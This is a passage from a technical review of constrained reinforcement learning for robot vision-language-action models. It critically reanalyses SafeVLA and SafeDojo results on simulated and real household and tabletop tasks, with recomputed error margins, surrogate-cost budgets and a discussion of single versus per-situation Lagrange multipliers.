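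The second headline number, a 3.85% gain in success, is a relative change over FLaRe. Averaged over the tasks, SafeVLA succeeds 81% of the time and FLaRe 78%, a difference of about three percentage points (81/78 ≈ 1.0385).

The size of the cost reduction depends heavily on the chosen budget. If the budget is 20% of FLaRe's cost, a policy that uses all of it will show a reduction of about 80%. With a budget of 50%, the reduction on the finding task was 52%. Training brought the cost down to roughly the chosen budget while the robot kept completing its tasks, which is more informative than the size of the reduction.

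FLaRe is also an unsafe baseline. Training for success alone tripled SPOC's cost on the fetching task, from 13.97 to 43.36. Compared with SPOC, SafeVLA's cost is 86% lower for finding and 96% lower for picking up, but only 42% lower for fetching. The fetching figure somewhat understates SafeVLA's improvement, because SPOC completes so few fetches. Dividing average cost by the success rate gives about 100 units of cost per completed fetch for SPOC, 72 for FLaRe and 13 for SafeVLA.

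### Fetching remains costly

After safety training, a fetch still has an average cost of about eight units, whereas finding and picking up as separate tasks have costs of 1.85 and 0.37, a total of 2.2. One difference is that the pick-up task places the robot in front of the right surface, while a fetching robot has to start picking up from wherever its search ended. Another is the cost limit, which was about 8.7 for SafeVLA on fetching because FLaRe's cost on that task was high. With that limit, the multiplier put no pressure on the policy to reduce the cost much further. Training with a limit of 2.3 would show how much of the remaining cost is avoidable.

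The policy may not have met even the looser limit. The main results list its fetching cost as 8.084, but the results on visual changes list 8.984 for the same policy in unchanged scenes, with the same success rate. This looks like a misprint, but both numbers went into further calculations. The 83.58% headline figure follows from 8.084, and the average effect of the visual changes on fetching follows from 8.984. Using 8.984 would lower the headline figure only to 82.1%, but it would put the policy about 4% over the estimated budget instead of 7% under it.

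Chance alone could explain a difference of this size. If the cost per fetch episode had a standard deviation of only 4, an average over 172 episodes would have a 95% margin of error of ±0.6, which is about the gap between 8.084 and the estimated limit.

### Which differences are larger than chance?

Zhang and colleagues report no error bars, but the standard error of each success rate can be estimated from the number of test scenes, assuming one episode per scene. For a success rate p over n episodes, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin below is 1.96 times the standard error of the difference between the two policies' success rates.

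| Task | Episodes | SafeVLA's gain over FLaRe | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 200 | 4.3 points | ±7.1 |
| Pick up | 171 | 1.6 points | ±5.7 |
| Find and fetch | 172 | 3.2 points | ±10.2 |
| Average | 543 | 3.0 points | ±4.6 |

None of the gains exceeds its margin of error, so the data do not show that SafeVLA is better at the tasks. A large loss is unlikely, though, because the interval for the average gain runs from −1.6 to +7.6 points. If both policies faced the same scenes, comparing them scene by scene would probably give narrower margins.

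SafeVLA's advantage over FLaRe-RS is clearer. Its success rate is 11.5 points higher (±7.6) for finding and 18.7 points higher (±10.3) for fetching. For picking up, their success rates are level, but FLaRe-RS's cost is about 20 times SafeVLA's.

The reductions in cost relative to FLaRe also look too large to be chance. A plot of single-episode costs shows a maximum of 10 for SafeVLA and 358 for FLaRe. The plot probably covers only the finding task, because the accompanying correlation statistics imply about 190 episodes. Costs between 0 and 10 with an average of 1.854 have a standard deviation of at most √(1.854 × 8.146) ≈ 3.9, and the same calculation for FLaRe gives at most 65. Even with these worst-case values, the difference in average cost is 10.5, with a margin of error of about ±9.1.

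No maximum is available for the other two tasks. Chance could explain the reductions in those tasks only if the standard deviation of FLaRe's costs were more than five times their average, which is about the worst case for the finding task.

The worst-case margin for SafeVLA's cost on the finding task is ±0.54, so its average could be as high as 2.39, just above the budget of 2.32. The true spread is probably smaller than the worst case.

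These margins reflect only the choice of test episodes. Training with different random seeds can also produce different policies, and the paper doesn't state how many training runs each number is based on. In the navigation experiments by Spoor and colleagues, the standard deviation across seeds reached about 30% of the cost limit. Variation of that size could easily push SafeVLA's cost above its budget, but not close to FLaRe's cost.

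Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to two other robot policies, EmbCLIP and Embodied-Codebook, each with two image encoders. They tested all four versions on Safety-CHORES and on three older sets of simulated rooms. Cost fell in all 16 combinations, by 67% to 95%. Success rose in eight and fell in eight, with changes between −3.8 and +6.7 points. These results support the cost reductions more firmly than the main table does, because reductions that recur across models are less likely to come from a lucky training run. They also suggest that the average effect on success is small.

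Before safety training, these four policies had 2.4 to 4.9 times as much cost on Safety-CHORES as on the older sets, under the same rules. The new scenes evidently cause more violations, which makes them useful for both training and testing.

### The costliest episodes

Zhang and colleagues write that SafeVLA eliminates episodes with a cost above 10 and reduces the worst-case cost to one thirty-fifth of FLaRe's. FLaRe's cost reached 326 units even in a successful episode.

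"Eliminates" is too strong. Even if none of about 190 episodes had a cost above 10, the true rate of such episodes could still be as high as 1.6% at 95% confidence. The claim also fails for fetching when the colours of the house change, because the average cost was 15.3 and some episodes must therefore have had costs above 15.

The safe success rate can't be calculated from the averages, but they do put an upper limit on it. If no episode has a cost above 10, an average cost of 1.854 means that at least 18.5% of episodes include a violation. The safe success rate for finding objects is therefore at most 81.5%. It could be much lower, because the average could be the same if nearly every episode included one or two violations. For someone deciding whether to put the robot in a home, the safe success rate would be at least as useful as the average cost.

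### Was the learned multiplier better than a fixed penalty?

To test whether the multiplier needs to be learned, Zhang and colleagues also trained with fixed penalty weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on the finding task. The fixed weights that met the budget all produced lower success rates than the learned multiplier. They conclude that adjusting the weight during training gives a better balance between safety and performance.

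Four weights spaced a factor of ten apart are a coarse search. In the two-route example, a weight of 0.01 would make the robot always take the quick route, with a cost of 5, and the other three would make it always take the careful route, with a cost of 1. None would come close to the budget of 2. A real policy usually changes less abruptly, so a weight of 0.3 or 3 might well have ended nearer the budget with higher success. A run with λ fixed at the value SafeVLA's multiplier reached late in training would be a much stronger comparison.

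The fixed-weight runs may also differ from SafeVLA in more than the weight. The caption describes them as SafeVLA with fixed coefficients, but their labels use the abbreviation for reward shaping. Reward shaping trains a single critic to predict reward minus penalty, whereas SafeVLA has a separate critic for cost. If the fixed-weight runs had only one critic, that could explain part of the difference in results.

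The published settings list the same learning rates, batch size and clipping range for FLaRe-RS and SafeVLA, but they don't include FLaRe-RS's penalty weight or how it was chosen. On the pick-up task, FLaRe-RS had a slightly higher cost than plain FLaRe, 7.50 against 7.08, so its penalty seems to have been far too weak there. Tuning the weight separately for each task might have fixed this.

SafeVLA's multiplier apparently needed no such search, since every task appears to use the same settings, taken from a software library's example. This is a practical advantage because a developer who wants a certain average cost can specify it and train once, instead of retraining with different weights until the policy reaches that cost. The experiment supports this advantage better than it supports the claim that a learned multiplier leads to a better final policy than the best fixed one.

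### What happens with other budgets?

Training with three different budgets on the finding task gives the clearest evidence that the multiplier works as intended. An early version of the paper also splits the cost into one part for the robot and one for objects.

| Budget | Average cost | Robot part | Object part | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 (10% of FLaRe's) | 1.16 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 82.2% |
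| 2.32 (20%) | 1.85 | 1.70 | 0.16 | 86.5% |
| 5.80 (50%) | 5.91 | 5.50 | 0.41 | 86.8% |

At the tightest and loosest budgets, the final cost is within 2% of the limit. A fixed penalty could match one of these limits by luck, but would be unlikely to match both, since they differ by a factor of five. The match also held in houses that were not in the training set.

Tightening the budget from 5.80 to 2.32 barely reduced success. Under the looser budget, the robot still used the extra allowance, probably because nothing discourages pointless bumps once λ has fallen to zero. The further drop in success to 82.2% at the tightest budget is within the margin of error, though Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that a very strict limit may reduce success.

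Because all five rules share one multiplier, the budget gives a developer little control over the object part of the cost. When the budget rises from 1.16 to 5.80, the object part only doubles, while the robot part grows almost sixfold. At the middle budget, objects account for 8% of the total cost. A developer who mainly worries about broken belongings would need a separate limit and multiplier for objects.

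### Training without hazards

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the training method but replaced the houses with simple one-room scenes that contained none of the five hazards. On the normal finding test, the resulting policy had a cost of 5.01 and a success rate of 64.5%, compared with 1.85 and 86.5% for the full method. Its cost was slightly higher than that of FLaRe-RS, which had trained in the full scenes with a fixed penalty.

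The theory predicts a result like this. If the training scenes give the robot few chances to cause harm, the measured cost stays low and λ does not rise. The constraint can then hold throughout training without the policy learning anything about hazards. How strongly a safety budget constrains the policy therefore depends on the situations in which the developer measures cost.

However, the experiment adds multiple rooms and hazards at the same time. A robot trained only in single rooms has not practised moving between rooms, which probably explains much of the drop in success. It may also explain some of the extra cost, since a lost robot spends more time near walls and door frames. A test in multi-room houses without the hazards would have separated the two effects.

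### Changed colours, lighting and materials

The next test changed the look of the simulated houses by varying the brightness and tint of the light, the colours of walls, floors, doors and ceilings, or the materials of objects. A final condition combined all three changes. The table gives average costs.

| Change | Find an object | Pick up | Find and fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.85 | 0.37 | 8.98 |
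| Colour | 3.10 | 1.82 | 15.34 |
| Light | 2.49 | 0.69 | 8.52 |
| Material | 2.98 | 0.64 | 8.24 |
| All three | 3.21 | 0.41 | 12.50 |
| Budget | 2.32 | about 1.4 | about 8.7 |

Success fell by only 4.2, 1.5 and 2.5 points on average, but safety cost was less stable. On the finding task, it exceeded the training budget under every change, by 7% to 38%. New wall and floor colours raised the safety cost of fetching to 77% above its estimated budget. Zhang and colleagues call the safety costs "highly stable", which describes some of the entries in this table but not these.

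Averaged over the four changes, the policy's cost was still 76% below FLaRe's cost in normal scenes for finding, 87% below for picking up and 74% below for fetching. Much of the safe behaviour it learned therefore carries over to houses that look different, even though it no longer stays within the budget. FLaRe's cost would probably rise in the changed scenes too, so a direct comparison might favour SafeVLA even more.

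Some of the variation in the table is probably noise. The combined condition includes new wall and floor colours, yet it has a lower cost than the colour condition on two of the three tasks. For picking up, the colour condition's cost is more than four times as high. A few high-cost episodes could produce this pattern, which is another reason to report the spread.

All of these changes were visual. The robot's weight, the floor's friction and the delay between command and movement stayed the same, although these can differ greatly between a simulator and a home.

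### When the task is impossible

To test what happens when a robot can't carry out an instruction, Zhang and colleagues gave the policies unfamiliar goals and instructions. Every policy succeeded in fewer than 10% of these cases. SafeVLA had an average cost of 2.20, compared with 14.63 for SPOC and 71.68 for FLaRe.

FLaRe's figure is also nearly five times SPOC's. Training for success alone seems to have produced a robot that keeps trying and hitting things when it can't succeed, since nothing in its reward makes giving up better than another collision.

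SafeVLA's low cost on impossible tasks comes at least partly from moving less. The paper reports that the robot explores cautiously for a while and then often stops. One of its 20 actions ends the episode. The project page's examples of impossible tasks are all fetching tasks, and SafeVLA's cost on ordinary fetching tasks is about 8, so it appears to cause less harm on impossible tasks than on possible ones. Stopping is sensible when a task is impossible, but the total cost per episode can't distinguish a robot that moves carefully from one that hardly moves. Reporting the cost per step or per metre travelled would help.

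The videos of these cases are weaker evidence than the averages. In their commentary, Zhang and colleagues often describe what the safer robot is "more likely" to do, such as stop before it hits a harpoon or keep well clear of it, but a single video cannot establish a tendency.

### Is safety independent of success?

On the project page, Zhang and colleagues go further and describe SafeVLA's safety as independent of task success. They base this on the correlation between an episode's cost and whether it succeeded. For FLaRe, the correlation is −0.39, so higher-cost episodes tend to fail. For SafeVLA, it is −0.18 with a p-value of 0.0136, which means that if cost and success were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would arise in about 1.4% of tests.

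SafeVLA sets the threshold for significance at 1% and treats the result as showing no correlation. At the more common threshold of 5%, the same p-value would count as evidence of a correlation. A p-value above the threshold shows only that the data don't establish a correlation at that level, not that there is none. With about 190 episodes, a 95% confidence interval for SafeVLA's correlation runs from −0.31 to −0.04, which excludes zero.

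The results better support the more modest claim that cost and success are less strongly correlated for SafeVLA than for FLaRe. SafeVLA's correlation is about half as strong, and the p-value for the difference is about 0.02 if the two sets of episodes are independent. Cost accounts for about 3% of the variation in success for SafeVLA, compared with 16% for FLaRe. The impossible tasks support the same conclusion without relying on a threshold, since the robot's cost stayed low when it almost never succeeded.

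### From the simulator to a home

The May 2025 version of the paper lists the lack of a physical test as a main limitation. The final version adds a demonstration on a real robot that uses estimated object poses (positions and orientations). The demonstration is qualitative, so it provides no success rate or safety cost to compare with the simulated results. It shows that the approach can run on hardware, but not how often violations would occur during ordinary use in a real house.

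Zhang and colleagues also note that the safety rules apply regardless of the instruction. A robot told to switch off a lit stove would add to its cost by touching the stove, just like a robot that brushed against it on the way to the fridge. They suggest making the rules depend on the instruction in future work, and recommend barriers or filters outside the policy for real-world robots.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) released the benchmark's data under an open licence in *safety-chores*, so other teams can repeat the simulated tests. Repeating them with several training seeds, and reporting each policy's safe success rate and the spread of its costs, would require no new method and would settle most of the statistical doubts about the main table.

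## What has been measured on billion-parameter robot models?

Very few experiments have trained a billion-parameter robot model under a cost budget. The most detailed is SafeDojo (June 2026), which fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter VLA to avoid obstacles. For comparison, it also trained the same VLA with SafeVLA's Lagrangian PPO. Both methods increased the share of tasks that a simulated robot arm completed without a collision. The results are weaker evidence about the Lagrange multiplier itself, which had only 20 to 100 updates to adapt.

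### Training inside a learned video model

SafeDojo fine-tunes OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA. It uses a version that picks actions from discrete bins and therefore gives the probabilities that GRPO needs. During training, a video model with 14 billion parameters takes the place of a real or simulated robot by predicting what the camera would show if the arm carried out the proposed actions.

The policy generates 16 attempts from one starting image and instruction. It outputs eight control steps at a time, the video model predicts the next eight frames, and the policy continues from there. Each attempt can last up to 240 steps, or 512 for tasks with two objects to place.

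Two smaller networks grade each attempt. A classifier with 86 million parameters estimates from each predicted frame whether the task is complete. A safety head with one million parameters takes the video model's internal representation of the scene and the next eight proposed steps, and outputs the probability of touching the obstacle at each step. The video model and both graders are trained on 1,500 simulated recordings per group of four tasks, and half of the recordings include a collision.

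The reward r is the average success score over the attempt, so finishing early earns more. The cost c is the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities. As in Constrained GRPO, the program normalizes reward and cost separately within the group before combining them:

A = Z_r − λZ_c

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.05 × (average c − 0.2))

The budget is 0.2 and the dual step size is 0.05. *SafeDojo* calls c a surrogate for the cumulative cost of a CMDP, so the budget limits the surrogate rather than the cumulative cost itself.

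### What a budget of 0.2 allows

An imagined attempt has no real contacts to count, only predicted probabilities of contact. Adding these up over every step would let small errors accumulate. If the safety head gave every harmless step a 2% chance of contact, a clean attempt of 240 steps would have a predicted cost of 4.8. Averaging over the whole attempt would understate short collisions, because one lasting eight steps would add only 0.03. The paper says it uses the 16 riskiest steps so that a short collision still has a noticeable effect on the predicted cost.

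The drawback is that the surrogate no longer measures how much contact occurs. The table shows the surrogate's value for a safety head that makes no errors.

| Contact in one attempt | Cumulative cost | Surrogate cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 3 | 0.19 |
| 16 steps | 16 | 1 |
| 160 steps | 160 | 1 |

Once an attempt has 16 steps of contact, further contact doesn't count against the budget. A policy can therefore meet a budget of 0.2 by touching the obstacle for three steps in every attempt, or for 160 steps in only one attempt out of five. Depending on how long contacts last, this budget can permit collisions in 20% to 100% of attempts.

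Errors in the safety head also shift the budget. Its ROC-AUC on held-out imagined attempts was between 91% and 97%, where 50% is chance. This score measures how reliably the head ranks contact steps above harmless ones. Halving all of its probabilities would halve the measured cost without changing the score. The multiplier rule depends on how large the probabilities are, and the paper doesn't report whether they are too high or too low.

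*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) examines how scorer bias affects the training of a two-billion-parameter vision-language model to decline harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. If a learned scorer overstates the true rate of an event by b and the multiplier settles at a positive value, training holds the true rate at the budget minus b. In Han's experiment, the scorer overstated the refusal rate by 0.16, more than the entire budget of 0.10, so no policy could satisfy the constraint. The multiplier kept rising even though, by an independent judge's count, the model refused only about 2% of harmless requests. If a scorer understates the rate, the constraint can look satisfied from the start, in which case the multiplier falls to zero.

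### SafeVLA and SafeDojo on SafeLIBERO

The main test used SafeLIBERO, a benchmark from *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) that adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 tabletop tasks. At Level I the obstacle is near the object the robot must pick up, and at Level II it is further away, in the arm's path. Each level has 800 test episodes, 50 per task.

All the policies in SafeDojo's comparison started from the same supervised checkpoint, which had been trained on collision-free demonstrations. They were then trained only on Level I. PPO here means training for task reward alone. WMPO is an earlier method that also trains inside a video model but has no safety constraint. The share of successes with a collision can be calculated from the two rates before it.

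| Training | Level I: success | Level I: safe success | Successes with a collision | Level II: success | Level II: safe success | Successes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 52.12% | 39.00% | 25% | 52.12% | 43.38% | 17% |
| PPO | 54.12% | 39.88% | 26% | 52.12% | 43.25% | 17% |
| WMPO | 60.62% | 44.88% | 26% | 55.75% | 46.12% | 17% |
| SafeVLA | 54.25% | 45.00% | 17% | 56.50% | 49.50% | 12% |
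| SafeDojo | 64.50% | 53.25% | 17% | 57.00% | 49.62% | 13% |

The SafeVLA row reports a direct test of Lagrangian PPO on a large VLA. Compared with PPO that optimizes reward alone, Lagrangian PPO raised safe success by 5 points at Level I and 6 points at Level II. At Level I, the overall success rate hardly changed, so almost all of the gain came from a larger share of successes being safe.

SafeDojo's lead of 8.25 points over SafeVLA at Level I, by contrast, comes from completing more tasks, since about 17% of successful episodes included a collision in both methods. Training in a video model may be one reason, because WMPO also completed more tasks than SafeVLA at Level I. Another possible reason is that SafeDojo and WMPO trained a separate policy for each task, while SafeVLA apparently trained one for each group of four tasks.

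Chance could plausibly explain some of the gaps, but not all of them. The margins below treat the 800 episodes as independent.

| Difference in safe success | Level I | Level II |
|---|---|---|
| PPO minus supervised | +0.9 ± 4.8 points | −0.1 ± 4.9 points |
| SafeVLA minus PPO | +5.1 ± 4.8 points | +6.3 ± 4.9 points |
| SafeDojo minus SafeVLA | +8.3 ± 4.9 points | +0.1 ± 4.9 points |

SafeVLA's gain over PPO only just exceeds the margin of error at Level I, but the gain is similar at both levels, and pooling the two levels gives a gain of 5.7 ± 3.4 points. SafeDojo's advantage over SafeVLA is clear at Level I but absent at Level II, where the obstacles are in positions that neither method trained on. These margins don't include variation between training runs, which the paper does not report.

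### Fewer collisions, but how much less contact?

Readers can use the paper's results for individual tasks to look at collisions separately from task success. The table averages all 16 tasks and includes failed episodes.

| Training | Level I: no collision | Level I: steps in contact | Level II: no collision | Level II: steps in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 63.9% | 18.2 | 70.6% | 13.3 |
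| PPO | 61.4% | 19.4 | 70.4% | 15.3 |
| SafeVLA | 71.3% | 16.1 | 75.9% | 13.4 |
| SafeDojo | 72.8% | 10.6 | 73.8% | 11.2 |

The number of steps in contact is the measure here closest to cumulative cost. Compared with the supervised policy, SafeVLA lowered it by 11% at Level I and did not lower it at Level II. On its own benchmark, with a much smaller network, SafeVLA had reduced cost by 81–95% relative to training for success alone.

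The starting point explains part of the difference. The small network had learned from shortest paths that ran close to furniture, whereas OpenVLA-OFT had learned from collision-free demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT without training it on collision-free demonstrations, it avoided collisions in 6–20% of episodes, depending on the group of tasks. SafeDojo's supervised checkpoint avoided them in 67% of episodes across both levels, and the two constrained methods reached 73–74%. The comparison is rough because the studies trained the model differently, but it suggests that safe demonstrations prevented many more collisions than the constraint did.

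The SafeVLA run may also have had unsuitable settings. *SafeDojo* does not report the run's budget, what counted as cost, or the starting value of the multiplier λ, so readers cannot tell whether the policy met its budget. If the run used the original starting value of 0.001 and dual step size of 0.035 with Adam, λ could have reached only about 0.7 after 20 updates. A longer run or a higher starting value might have reduced contact further.

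Neither constrained method clearly helped with the longest tasks, in which the arm places two objects. At Level I, safe success on these tasks was 34.0% for the supervised policy, 31.0% for SafeVLA and 34.0% for SafeDojo. SafeDojo may not have improved partly because of prediction errors, since an imagined attempt of 512 steps requires 64 predictions, each based on the previous ones. Its safety head was also least accurate on these tasks.

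The test conditions on these tasks also differed slightly. On two of them, the filter-based method AEGIS never succeeded and always used exactly 500 steps, which must have been its time limit. SafeVLA averaged 584 steps on one of the same tasks, so its limit must have been higher. Extra time should make success more likely, but it also gives a stuck arm longer to press against an obstacle.

### Why the starting value matters so much

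The ablations all use one Level I task, picking up a bowl from between a small dish and a plate. The supervised policy completed the task in 20% of episodes, and did so without a collision in 10% of episodes. The first set of runs started with λ at 0.3.

| Variant | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60% | 48% |
| Multiplier frozen | 68% | 46% |
| No safety constraint | 40% | 34% |
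| No task reward | 3% | 3% |

Without the safety head, safe success was 38%. Freezing the multiplier changed safe success by only two points, which is one episode out of the 50 in each run and well within the margin of error of about 20 points. Some ablations may have used more episodes, since a rate of 3% is impossible with 50, but even 100 would leave a margin of 14 points. The safety signal seems to help on this task, but there is no good evidence that adapting its weight does.

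Changing the starting value had a much larger effect.

| Starting λ | Success | Safe success | Successes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% | 22% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 48% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% | 28% |

The main reason is that λ moves slowly with a dual step size of 0.05 and a cost between 0 and 1, as the next table shows.

| Average surrogate cost | Change in λ per update | After 20 updates | After 100 updates |
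|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.010 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| 0.3 | +0.005 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| 0.6 | +0.020 | +0.40 | +2.00 |

Even if the safety head never predicted any contact, λ would need 40 updates to fall from 0.6 to 0.2. At a cost of 0.1, it would need 80. The policy changes much faster, and has learned most of what it will learn before λ has moved far. In the run that started with λ at 0.2, success rose from 20% to 74% in at most 100 updates. SafeVLA's original runs had at least 3,660 rounds, which gave λ time to adjust even from a badly chosen starting value.

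With separate normalization, the starting value of λ also takes full effect immediately. At λ = 0.6, a predicted cost one standard deviation higher cancels 0.6 standard deviations of reward, even if all 16 attempts are fairly safe and their predicted costs barely differ. Early in training, about three attempts in 16 succeed. The obstacle stands near the bowl, so reaching for the bowl probably raises the predicted risk. A heavy penalty can therefore discourage the attempts that would teach the policy the task, and lowering λ later doesn't bring them back.

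This explanation fits the fall in success at 0.6 better than it fits the rest of the table. A heavier penalty should at least lower the share of successes that involve a collision, but that share was highest at 0.6. The weaker penalty at 0.1 should have left the policy freer to learn the task, yet it succeeded less often than at 0.2. Each row seems to come from a single training run, so random variation in training may account for much of the pattern.

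SafeDojo's main experiments use 0.2, and the 58% from this ablation also appears in the main results, so the setting was chosen on a test task. This has little effect on the headline result, since excluding that task only reduces SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA at Level I from 8.3 to 7.5 points.

### A budget with room to spare

At the chosen checkpoint, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget, so the constraint was slack. At a saddle point, a slack constraint has a multiplier λ of zero. If the cost stayed at 0.101, λ would fall by about 0.005 per update and take about 40 updates to go from 0.2 to zero. After that, a longer run would have become ordinary GRPO for task reward until the cost rose above the budget again.

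The paper does not give the final value of λ. If it was still positive, the result depended on the value λ happened to have when training ended. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that a multiplier can hold a large VLA at a chosen cost. SafeVLA tested three cost limits and found that the final cost followed the limit, but no equivalent test exists at this scale.

The predicted cost may also have been too low. On the bowl task, the chosen policy touched the obstacle in 28% of its simulator test episodes, for an average of 31 steps per episode with contact. If every contact lasted at least 16 steps and the safety head detected it, the surrogate cost would be 0.28, well over the budget. The cost would be lower if a few contacts were long and most were short, which the averages can't rule out. If the true surrogate cost was 0.28 and the measured one 0.10, Han's result implies that the multiplier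 would have allowed a true cost of up to 0.38. *SafeDojo* cautions that meeting the surrogate budget does not establish that the deployed policy satisfies the original constraint.

### Fifty trials per method on real robots

SafeDojo then tested seven methods on Franka robot arms. Each of the five tasks, which included putting bread into a toaster and stacking blocks with two arms, had a box in the arm's path. Each method had ten trials per task, or 50 in total. WoVR is another method that trains in a video model without a safety constraint.

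| Method | Successes out of 50 | Safe successes out of 50 | Successes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 10 | 5 | 5 of 10 |
| AEGIS filter | 9 | 8 | 1 of 9 |
| PPO | 18 | 7 | 11 of 18 |
| WMPO | 26 | 9 | 17 of 26 |
| WoVR | 33 | 11 | 22 of 33 |
| SafeVLA | 20 | 18 | 2 of 20 |
| SafeDojo | 38 | 35 | 3 of 38 |

The three methods that trained only for reward hit the box in 50 of their 77 successful trials, while SafeVLA and SafeDojo hit it in 5 of their 58. This is the clearest sign that safety training changed how a large VLA behaves. SafeVLA's safe success rate was 22 percentage points higher than PPO's, with a margin of error of about 16 points, and SafeDojo's was 34 points higher than SafeVLA's, with a margin of about 18.

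The contrast is much sharper than in simulation, where the constraint reduced the share of successes with a collision only from 26% to 17% at Level I. A single box in a predictable place may be easier to avoid than SafeLIBERO's varied obstacles. The training for these trials is also partly unclear. SafeDojo adapted to each task using 50 collision-free demonstrations and its simulated recordings, with no unsafe data from real robots. PPO and SafeVLA normally learn by acting in an environment, but the paper does not describe which one they used for the physical tasks.

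Collecting that experience on a real robot would have risked damage. In simulation, a single SafeVLA policy for one group of tasks had 4,282 unsafe episodes during training. SafeDojo used 750 recorded collisions for the same group and added none during policy training. Avoiding collisions this way takes a lot of computing, with 32 GPUs for policy training and a video model twice the size of the VLA.

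### How few studies there are

As of early December 2026, only one other paper appears to report fine-tuning a robot VLA of this size with a learned multiplier on cost. Tayal and Nambi used SafeVLA's algorithm as a baseline for a different safety method that they proposed. They found that the baseline raised OpenVLA-OFT's safe success from 10% to 34% over 200 simulated episodes in which an arm had to reach past a cylinder. Girgis and colleagues trained a closely related three-billion-parameter model, but it plans a car's path and doesn't control a robot step by step. No such study seems to exist for π0 or π0.5. *BEE* has a learned multiplier but leaves π0.5 itself frozen.

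Such work was already scarce in April 2026, when Li and colleagues gave constrained safety alignment one short subsection in their survey of VLA safety. More recent work on constraints often uses small networks, like the 64-unit policies of Tetteh and Fleming, or leaves the large model unchanged. *VLA-Stem* (2026), for example, proposes a lightweight safety mechanism trained by reinforcement learning to accompany a VLA.

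Filters that correct a frozen model's actions have produced larger gains in collision avoidance. On SafeLIBERO, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 avoided collisions from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot also completed more tasks. Hu and colleagues report an increase from 17.1% to 68.9% with AEGIS. The correction itself takes less than half a millisecond per step.

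A filter can also greatly reduce task success. In SafeDojo's Level I tests, adding AEGIS to OpenVLA-OFT raised the share of collision-free episodes from 63.9% to 81.5% but cut task success from 52.1% to 32.4%. Hu and colleagues had noticed that the filter may cause failures by steering the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high above the table, from which the VLA fails to recover.

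Training on more demonstrations is another alternative to using a Lagrange multiplier. In *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), increasing the number of demonstrations per task from 50 to 500 lowered OpenVLA-OFT's collision rate from 20.0% to 11.7% without reinforcement learning. Even with 500 demonstrations per task, the model completed only 42.7% of its tasks.

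## Does one multiplier for every situation limit the method?

One multiplier λ is enough if the goal is to keep the average cost within a budget, because that is a single constraint. If the robot has to stay within a limit in every situation separately, one λ is usually not enough. ShieldVLA instead trains the policy on reward alone in situations where it estimates that the robot can stay safe, and on safety alone elsewhere. Other methods use a network that outputs a different λ for each situation. ShieldVLA had lower costs than Lagrangian PPO in five simulated environments, but its results don't show that the single multiplier caused the difference.

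### The same price everywhere

Lagrangian PPO weights cost by the same multiplier, λ, in an empty hallway and next to a lit stove. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* (Zhang et al.) argues that this makes a policy too cautious in safe places while leaving it unsafe in hazardous ones. The ShieldVLA paper (Tayal and Nambi) also argues that penalizing cost throughout training biases the policy towards caution, especially in long tasks.

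However, the same λ can produce different penalties in different situations, because the policy update subtracts λ times the cost advantage. In an empty hallway no action leads to a collision, so every cost advantage should be about zero, and λ should barely affect which way the robot moves.

In practice, a large λ can still make the robot overly cautious in the hallway, because it magnifies the cost critic's errors. If the critic wrongly assigns a cost advantage of 0.05 to moving forward, the penalty is 0.01 at λ = 0.2 but 0.5 at λ = 10. SafeVLA's division by 1 + λ also reduces the weight on reward, to 9% at λ = 10, so the robot may learn its task more slowly even in safe situations. A more accurate critic or a multiplier that overshoots less might fix both problems without a second multiplier.

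### One constraint, one multiplier

Suppose a robot spends half its episodes in a kitchen and half in a workshop. Each room has the quick route (reward 1.0, cost 5) and the careful route (cost 1) from the earlier example, and the budget is still 2. The careful route's reward is still 0.7 in the kitchen but only 0.4 in the workshop, where the detour is longer.

Taking the quick route adds four units of cost in either room. It increases reward by 0.3 in the kitchen (0.075 per unit of cost) and by 0.6 in the workshop (0.15 per unit). The table compares the best policy for an average budget of 2 with the best policy for a limit of 2 in each room.

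| Constraint | λ in kitchen | λ in workshop | Cost in kitchen | Cost in workshop | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 3 | 0.700 |
| At most 2 in each room | 0.075 | 0.15 | 2 | 2 | 0.663 |

With the average budget, the robot always takes the careful route in the kitchen and takes the quick route on half its trips in the workshop. This is the best policy under an average budget, because the robot uses the budget where each unit of cost earns the most reward. It is also the pattern that critics of the single multiplier describe as too cautious in one place and too costly in another.

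This holds more generally. Paternain and colleagues point out that the dual problem has exactly one variable per constraint, and they prove that solving it gives the best achievable reward under the conditions described in the first section. Giving each situation its own λ therefore can't improve on the best policy for an average budget, so the critics are really objecting to the average budget.

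Enforcing a separate limit in each room takes two multipliers, one per room. If λ is 0.075 in both rooms, the robot always takes the quick route in the workshop, at a cost of 5. If λ is 0.15 in both, it always takes the careful route in the kitchen and leaves half its allowance there unused.

Even with an average budget, the two routes through the workshop still tie in the way the first section described. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by making λ an input to the policy. They train the policy on many values of λ and keep updating λ while the robot works, so the policy switches between routes in the right proportion. With this method, the robot would have to measure its own safety cost during everyday use, which is harder in a home than in a simulator.

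### How ShieldVLA decides when to train for safety

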